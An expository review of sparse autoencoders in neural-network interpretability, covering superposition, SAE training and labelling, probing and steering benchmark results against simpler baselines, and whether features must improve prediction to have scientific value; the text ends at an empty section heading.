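# Standards for the scientific value of interpretable sparse features in neural networks

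## What sparse features are and how they are found

A neural network turns an input (a sentence, an image, the amino acids of a protein) into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is another, much simpler network that researchers train to rebuild those activations from a few active units out of a very large set. These units are the SAE's features, and people can name many of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Researchers now train SAEs on vision models and biological models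 in much the same way.

### The trouble with single neurons

A single neuron, whose output is one number in the activation, sometimes matches a single concept, meaning a property of an input that a person can state in words. Vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. A unit with one meaning like this is called monosemantic. Neurons in language models usually don't match single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, one with several meanings, in a small language model. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

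The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that a network represents each property it uses as a direction in activation space. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more properties than it has dimensions, provided it can tolerate interference. Interference occurs because reading one direction also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it. If most properties are absent from most inputs, few are present at once and the interference is rarely large.

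One number can represent two properties with little error if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, which adds 1 when the first property is present and subtracts 1 when the second is. A positive number then means the first property is present, and a negative number means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the reading accounts for about 99% of the variance of each. The best purely linear reading, with no cut-off at zero, accounts for at most half.

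Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained toy networks to represent five artificial properties in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important properties when all five were almost always present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when the properties were rare. The researchers had built the data, so they knew which properties it contained, and they warned that it was very unclear how much of the result carried over to real networks.

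Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that two properties can lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both properties, although the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Superposition in large trained networks therefore remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one, and the case for SAEs relies on it. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list from many activations.

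### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE takes in an activation $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes one value for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a template for one feature, and the product measures how well the activation matches it. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature that matches poorly drops out altogether. The result $z$ is the sparse code, a long list that is nearly all zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

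$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the activation, in proportion to its value $z_i$. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

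The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total feature value and so favours codes with few active features. The researcher sets $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy activations without separating them into components. The researcher doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, and neither term measures meaning. Any meaning the features have is a by-product of training the SAE to reconstruct activations with few active features.

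### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and stores three properties, using a geometry that Shi and colleagues analyse. "Citation" lies along the direction $(1, 0)$, "Korean text" along $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and "dialogue" along $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so the directions are 120° apart. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first changes with all three properties and the second with two.

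Now suppose training has gone as well as it could, and the SAE's three features point exactly along these directions, the encoder uses the same directions as templates, and all offsets are zero. Here is what the SAE does with four inputs. Each of the first three has a single property at strength 2. The fourth is a citation inside a Korean article, with "citation" at strength 2 and "Korean text" at strength 1.

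| Input | Activation | Code (citation, Korean, dialogue) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Korean text | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| Dialogue | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) | 0 |
| Citation in Korean text | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

In the first row, the activation $(2, 0)$ matches the three templates with strengths 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, and the resulting code is exactly right. Two dimensions can represent three properties without error as long as only one property is present at a time. On the fourth input, the match with "Korean text" is exactly zero because the citation's negative contribution cancels the Korean text's positive one. The SAE therefore misses the Korean, and it also understates the citation. If all three properties were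 present at equal strength, the activation would be $(0, 0)$, the same as for an empty input, and no method could tell the two apart.

An encoder with different weights could find the correct code for the fourth input, (2, 1, 0), but no encoder of this form gets every pair of properties right at every strength. More elaborate search procedures can, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them, partly because a method that is too powerful might find structure in the activations that the network itself cannot use.

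The L1 penalty also distorts the code. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, the exact code for the first row has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.2. Lowering the citation value from 2 to 1.95 raises the reconstruction error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195, so the total falls from 0.2 to 0.1975. Training therefore pushes every value below its true size, an effect called shrinkage.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dealt with this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values in the code and sets all others to zero:

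$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

In the TopK version, the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. At the same number of active features, this version rebuilt activations more accurately than the ReLU version, and the gap grew with dictionary size. The design has become common. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses it for the same reason, to avoid shrinkage.

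### What the researcher chooses and what the scores mean

Three numbers describe most SAEs. One is the count of active features per input, which papers call L0. Another is the size of the dictionary. The third is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

$\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so a score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average. The four inputs in the table give 1 − 0.75/14.25, or about 95%. Two of those inputs contained Korean text, and the "Korean text" feature missed one of them, so a dictionary can score very well on this measure and still miss a concept half the time.

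Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A stricter test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction in the running network and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. The result still depends heavily on the basis of comparison. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Their reconstruction preserved 98.2% of performance when measured against the damage from deleting the activation outright. By another measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The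 second figure seems much more informative, because deleting a whole activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary, because the activations do not determine it. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Large dictionaries also contain unused features. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, though Gao and colleagues later reduced the share of such dead features to 7% in their largest SAE.

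Good reconstruction and sparsity scores do not guarantee that a dictionary reveals any structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per input, by giving each activation its own feature, but would reveal no structure.

### Putting names to features

Nobody can read through a million features, so researchers hand the naming to a language model. The procedure, automated interpretation, dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied it to all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. It carries over to features directly:

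1. Run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, and collect the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, often mixed with some on which the feature is silent, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label alone to a language model and have it predict where the feature will be active in passages that played no part in step 2. The agreement between prediction and fact is the label's score.

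In the original form of step 3, the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Two versions that take less compute are now standard, and *Group-SAE* (2024) describes both. In detection, the model picks out whole passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it identifies the particular tokens that do.

OpenAI found that the vast majority of its labels for neurons scored poorly; only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. Features did better on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE features with neurons, random directions and the output of older statistical methods. The SAE features scored highest by a wide margin in the early layers but had almost no advantage in the last one. The paper also gives unselected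 examples. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

The procedure can produce misleading labels because the passages that activate a feature most strongly make it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. They therefore drew test passages evenly from the whole range of activation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels score significantly better when the examples in step 2 also come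 from the whole range.

The other weakness is that a label can be far too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly because the scoring method heavily rewarded correct matches and only lightly penalized the many false ones.

### From image patches to language models

The idea behind SAEs is older than language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on patches of natural photographs and obtained units that responded to edges at particular positions and angles, much as some cells in the visual cortex do. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that SAEs trained directly on images in the early 2010s also found edges, and that the TopK rule comes from that period.

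In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. separately trained SAEs on the internal activations of small language models and found features that people could name. The next year, Templeton et al. did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gao et al. for GPT-4. Templeton et al. also showed that a feature could affect the model's behaviour. When they forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

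Cunningham and colleagues concluded that superposition in language models can be resolved with a scalable method that needs no labels. The early papers were more cautious than their reception about whether features reflect how networks actually work. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it telling that similar features appeared in a second network trained from a different random start. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

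Since then, simple methods have outperformed SAEs in large tests, and researchers have found that dictionaries kept close to their random initialization can yield features whose labels score nearly as well as those from fully trained dictionaries. These results raise the question of whether scientists can still learn anything worthwhile from sparse features if they predict no better than something simpler. They also raise the question of what someone would have to show before claiming that a feature that looks like a concept captures something real, in the network or in the world.

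## How sparse features fare in prediction and steering contests

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They have mostly compared SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations, but a dictionary can do well on that measure without revealing anything. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) proposed a harder test. If SAEs help people understand networks, they should also improve performance on a practical task that is hard to fake, compared with strong baselines, meaning the methods a researcher would otherwise use.

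This argument assumes that a dictionary of the model's own concepts would help with tasks that depend on those concepts. If it would, failure on such tasks is evidence that SAEs haven't found the concepts. Critics of the contests have mostly disputed the assumption.

In prediction contests, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a text has some property. In steering contests, they try to make the model write about a chosen concept.

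### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open language models, and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 20, where the baseline probes worked best. They repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

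To build an SAE probe, they passed these activations through an existing SAE and picked the $k$ features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to those $k$ values alone. They used $k = 16$ and $k = 128$, and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each probe was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

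In practice, a researcher can try several probes but has to choose one without seeing the test data. The "quiver of arrows" test simulates this choice. For each dataset, it selects the baseline with the best AUC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and records that baseline's AUC on the test data. It then adds the SAE probes to the candidates and repeats the procedure. The change in test AUC measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines.

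With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe scored highest on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the candidates still lowered the average test AUC slightly. This can happen because validation data are limited, so a probe that scores highest by luck can replace a better one.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to lose under these easy conditions, so they also tested four conditions in which ordinary probes are hard to train well.

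| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of "yes" examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any level |
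| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows use a head-to-head comparison because the quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data, and they don't when labels are flipped or texts are altered.

One of the failures on shifted data involved a single feature for "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active in several languages. Kantamneni and Engels attribute the failure to the SAE's training data, which were mostly English. They also had a language model pick out features that looked irrelevant, and dropped those from the probe. This raised the AUC on shifted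 data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

Newer SAE designs have not improved probing results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction improved over the same period. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older ones on the probing task in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets. Small differences between designs are also hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench and found that a version of sparse probing called sae-probes was the most reliable of those tested, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly.

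### How better baselines reversed an earlier result

Kantamneni and Engels had first published a much more positive report. In a post subtitled "Absolutely something!", they tested over 60 datasets on the same model and layer. SAE probes outperformed the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and at higher noise levels on more than 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

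*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how these advantages disappeared. On the noisiest datasets, the researchers had been taking the best score on the test data. When they had to use validation data to choose between the SAE probe and the baseline, they could not reliably pick the better one, so the earlier successes were probably luck.

A second apparent advantage came from reading the whole text instead of only the last token. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset, about biological misuse, when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. The share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline it was beating still saw only the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw number in the activation doesn't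 make a fair rival either, because a single raw number usually has no clear meaning. So they built a baseline that learns where in the text to look:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. Training finds a direction $q$ that determines each token's weight and a direction $v$ that predicts the label from the weighted tokens. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included this attention probe.

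The case studies that had most excited the researchers were about faults in datasets. One dataset contained texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a single feature predicted the label with an AUC of about 0.8. The feature responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about authorship. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large sample of general text. That probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same fault.

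The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and on inspection the feature often looked right. A vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with those labels, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole cleaned test set, so the single feature must have done worse than the other two on the sentences whose labels were right. It would be more useful for finding labelling errors than for getting the best grammar classifier. It isn't essential for finding errors either, since logistic regression also flagged many truly ungrammatical sentences.

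Kantamneni and Engels still found this kind of work considerably easier with SAEs, because labels and tools for browsing features already existed. They also suspect that their logistic regression check would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important in a dataset. AUC does not measure either of these advantages of SAEs.

### Why a feature cannot add information

There is a general reason to expect SAE probes to lose when labelled data are plentiful. An SAE computes its features $z$ from the activation $x$ and from nothing else. For any label $y$, it follows that

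$$I(z; y) \le I(x; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. Anything that the features reveal about a label was already in the activation, and since SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, some of it has probably gone missing.

However, the inequality limits the best possible classifier, and a linear probe is often worse than that. In the earlier example of three properties in two dimensions, suppose the label is "at least one property is present". The activations for a citation, Korean text and dialogue are (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), which form a triangle around (0, 0), the activation for an empty input. No straight line can separate the centre of a triangle from all three corners, so no linear probe on the activation gets all four inputs right. The three SAE features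 add up to 2 on each of the three texts and to 0 on the empty input, so a linear probe on the features can classify all four inputs correctly.

The SAE has put the information here into a form that a linear probe can use, without adding any. Given enough examples, a small neural network could learn the same rule from the raw activations, so it matters that Kantamneni and colleagues included non-linear methods among their baselines.

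The form of the data matters more when there are few examples. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B fits about 3,500 weights. Given 20 labelled texts, a huge number of settings fit perfectly, and many of them will fail on new texts. A probe with only 16 features has far fewer settings that fit the examples but fail on new texts. If the label matches a concept in the dictionary, a handful of examples might be enough to find it. This built-in preference for some answers over others is called an inductive bias, and it is the only advantage that SAE features could have in these contests.

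Kantamneni and colleagues chose their four hard conditions because this bias seemed most likely to outweigh the lost information there. The lack of any gain under those conditions is therefore much stronger evidence against current SAEs than the slight loss under easy conditions, which was to be expected from the inequality.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and had trained the Gemma SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs. They reported a probing experiment on one practically important task, recognising harmful user requests.

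The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks (passages designed to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other collections and used jailbreaks absent from training. It also included alarming requests with a harmless twist, such as an instruction to only repeat the text in capital letters. The team expected a probe with a few features to hold up better on this set than an ordinary linear probe, which can more easily pick up accidental cues.

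Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. It had an AUC of 1.0 on ordinary held-out data and over 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did, and they did well on ordinary test data, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

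The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to test whether the SAE was discarding relevant information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, AUC was lower by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the shifted set. The reconstructions evidently kept almost all the information needed for familiar requests but lost some of what was needed for unfamiliar ones. Tests on ordinary data alone would have missed most of this loss.

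The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used SAE features to look for accidental differences between the two training collections and, through a feature for question marks, they found that only the harmless collection contained questions. Removing such differences helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed this difference with linear probes alone, though they accept that other methods could have found it.

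They found the result disheartening but not enough on its own to change the team's direction. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the few successes against proper baselines came from rather narrow settings. They argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

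Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts, which is not what it was meant to test. Marks argued that such classifiers might not generalise better, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, probes using a few of its features might still generalise no better than ordinary probes.

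A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post gave some reasons why a perfect SAE could lose to a baseline on the 113 datasets. The model might not represent the relevant concept at layer 20, or might not represent it as a direction at any layer. The label might combine more of the model's concepts than a probe with 16 features can cover. In all these cases, a baseline can still do fairly well by adding up many weak clues.

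Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe. However, a member of their team replied to Marks that scoring slightly below the probe would have been fine, but that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Either "harmful intent" is not one of the model's concepts, or the SAE learned it poorly.

Researchers can check part of this dispute with artificial data, because they decide which underlying features exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that linear probes, trained with labels on a large sample of artificial activations, detected the underlying features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) So an SAE can recover much of the true structure and still perform clearly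 worse than a supervised probe.

This supports Marks when data are plentiful, but it doesn't settle whether a perfect dictionary would help when labels are scarce. The probing results don't prove that SAE features are artefacts.

### AxBench and the steering contest

The Golden Gate Bridge feature had changed Claude's behaviour dramatically, which made steering look like a more natural strength of SAEs, but that demonstration had no baseline. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) supplied one, with a benchmark of 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma-2. The concepts came from the labels that automated interpretation had given to SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

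The benchmark has a detection task, which is to tell whether a text contains the concept, and a steering task. In the steering task, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and the method under test has to make it work the concept into a sensible reply. A language model then rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

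$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0. A model that talks fluently about baseball but ignores the request therefore scores 0.

On steering, SAE features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights on examples of the concept, scored 0.615.

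On detection, SAE features had an average AUC of 0.695. The best-known simple baseline, which uses the average activation of texts with the concept minus that of texts without it as a direction, reached 0.942. When Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.917. Most of the deficit thus came from poor labels, a problem that Wu and colleagues acknowledged, and the dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept.

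### What better feature selection concedes

Poor feature selection might also explain the steering scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that most features are either good indicators of what is in the input or effective at changing the output, but few are both. Automated interpretation uses only inputs, so a feature with an accurate label may have little effect when set to a high value. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among activation-editing methods at one of the two layers tested and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the other.

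In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automated labels altogether. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic, and measured how well each feature's activity on a post predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the resulting features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but they still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions.

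This supervision gives up much of what made SAEs attractive, because it requires a large collection of labelled text that could be used to train a probe or a LoRA directly. Keeping only the 50 best matches also favours the SAE, since it discards every tag for which the dictionary has no good feature. The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on other concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too.

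The features, however, came from training without labels. Picking one of about 131,000 features takes 17 bits, and picking one of the 20 steering strengths takes fewer than 5 more. Fitting a new direction means setting about 3,500 numbers. If so little supervision is enough to find a direction that steers well, the dictionary must already have contained it. Jørgensen and Hansen were also surprised to find that the features steered nearly as well when they were selected only by how well they matched the tags, and not by their effect on the output. This is some evidence that the features cause behaviour, which a later section discusses.

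The LoRA score that they came close to in early 2026, 0.615 from Wu and colleagues, now looks like the result of a weak LoRA baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a small LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, using the 500 AxBench concepts and the benchmark's original judging prompts. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the 0.615 also covers the larger Gemma model, but the difference is large enough to matter.

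SAE steering has since outperformed prompting on a smaller task. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to make models ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as a question about its causes or about alternatives. Each steering vector combined many SAE features, chosen using at least 10,000 example questions of the intended type. On Gemma-2-9B, with 100 features per vector, steering produced the intended type more often than a prompt did for five of the seven types. The largest gain was on questions about scope, where steering succeeded 92.5% of the time and the prompt 25.5%.

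A success rate that low suggests that the prompt for scope questions was poor. The steering results are also the best from many settings, with 17 strengths and two values of another parameter tried at each of two layers. Reporting the best of so many scores inflates a method's apparent performance, as did the test-set selection that misled Kantamneni and Engels. The contest also did not include a steering vector made from the same example questions without an SAE, so we can't separate the value of the features from the value of the labelled examples.

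## Whether scientific value requires better prediction

Sparse features have mostly lost to simpler methods in these contests, and some people conclude that they have no scientific value until they win. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a feature corresponds to real structure, in the network or in the world, it carries information.
2. Information improves prediction.
3. So a feature that does not improve prediction has shown no scientific value.

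Few researchers would fully defend the view that sparse features must improve prediction to have scientific value. Kantamneni and colleagues called their comparison on 113 datasets a single data point, not a general case against SAEs, and acknowledged that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only mildly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) come closer to this view in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Their checklist for successful interpretability research includes surpassing standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, but they also defend exploratory work that leads to no immediate action. The view is still worth testing, because anyone who cites a failure to beat baselines as proof that sparse features are worthless relies on it.

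### Information the baseline already has

A feature can carry a lot of information about a label and still add nothing to a baseline that already has that information. Breiman (2001) gives a medical example in *Statistical Modeling*, which argues for judging models by how well they predict. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Most assume that a certain kind of equation generated their data and then estimate its coefficients. A small minority, with whom Breiman sided, treat the process as unknown and look for whatever algorithm predicts best.

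Breiman's example has 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. He predicted survival with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees that differ at random. Its error rate was 12.3%, and two measurements, numbers 12 and 17, stood out as important. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and a forest using both did no better.

Adding measurement 17 to a model that already contains 12 will therefore bring no improvement, and which of the two a researcher rejects depends on which one they added first. Removing both could make the model much less accurate. The lack of improvement shows that the two measurements overlap, but it doesn't show whether either of them reflects the disease.

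SAE features are in the same position when compared with a baseline that uses the raw activation, because the activation already contains all the information in the features. Peng and colleagues use this point to explain why SAE features do worse than such baselines in probing.

### When the true model predicts worse

Even new information can make predictions worse, because a model has to learn from limited data how to use it. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the expected squared error on a new case:

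$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Bias is the systematic error of a model with the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the model's coefficients from a particular sample. Researchers who want to explain something try to remove the bias, while those who want to predict it try to minimize the total error, which is sometimes lowest for a false model with low variance.

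In the simplest case, an outcome depends on several predictors. One of them has a true coefficient $\beta$ and a variance of 1, and is uncorrelated with the others. The noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the researcher has $n$ cases.

- If the researcher keeps the predictor, the estimate of $\beta$ will miss the true value by a random amount with a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. This adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error.
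- If the researcher drops it, there is nothing to estimate, but every prediction now lacks the predictor's contribution. This adds $\beta^2$.

Dropping a real predictor therefore lowers the expected error when

$$\beta^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Shmueli gives the general condition for leaving out any number of predictors, and this is its simplest form. Here is the result for a coefficient of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1:

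| Cases | Error added by keeping the predictor | Error added by dropping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.010 | Drop |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Tie |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Keep |

The predictor has the same true effect in every row, and only the amount of data changes. Improved prediction is also weak evidence that an effect exists. With 200 cases the predictor is worth keeping for prediction, but its true coefficient is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so a typical sample would not provide convincing evidence of the effect.

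The researcher could instead keep the predictor and shrink its estimated coefficient. With 50 cases, multiplying the estimate by one third cuts the added error to about 0.007, which is lower than the error from using the full estimate or dropping the predictor. So the information does improve prediction if the researcher gives it the right weight, but that weight depends on the true size of the effect, which the researcher doesn't know. Practical methods have to choose the weight from the same limited data, so they lose some of the benefit.

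Breiman's hepatitis data show a similar pattern. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% with all 19 measurements and 15.7% with measurement 12 alone. The difference is only two or three patients, and Breiman chose measurement 12 after seeing the random forest's results on the same data, so the example is not strong evidence.

Variance is a weak explanation for the SAE probes' failure to improve prediction. The baseline has far more weights to estimate, so variance should hurt it more when there are few examples. Selecting 16 features from as many as a million also introduces errors, which could explain some of the failure with 20 examples, but much less plausibly with 1,024. Shmueli's result shows that something can be real without improving prediction, but it doesn't show that the features these probes used were real.

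### Accurate predictions from false models

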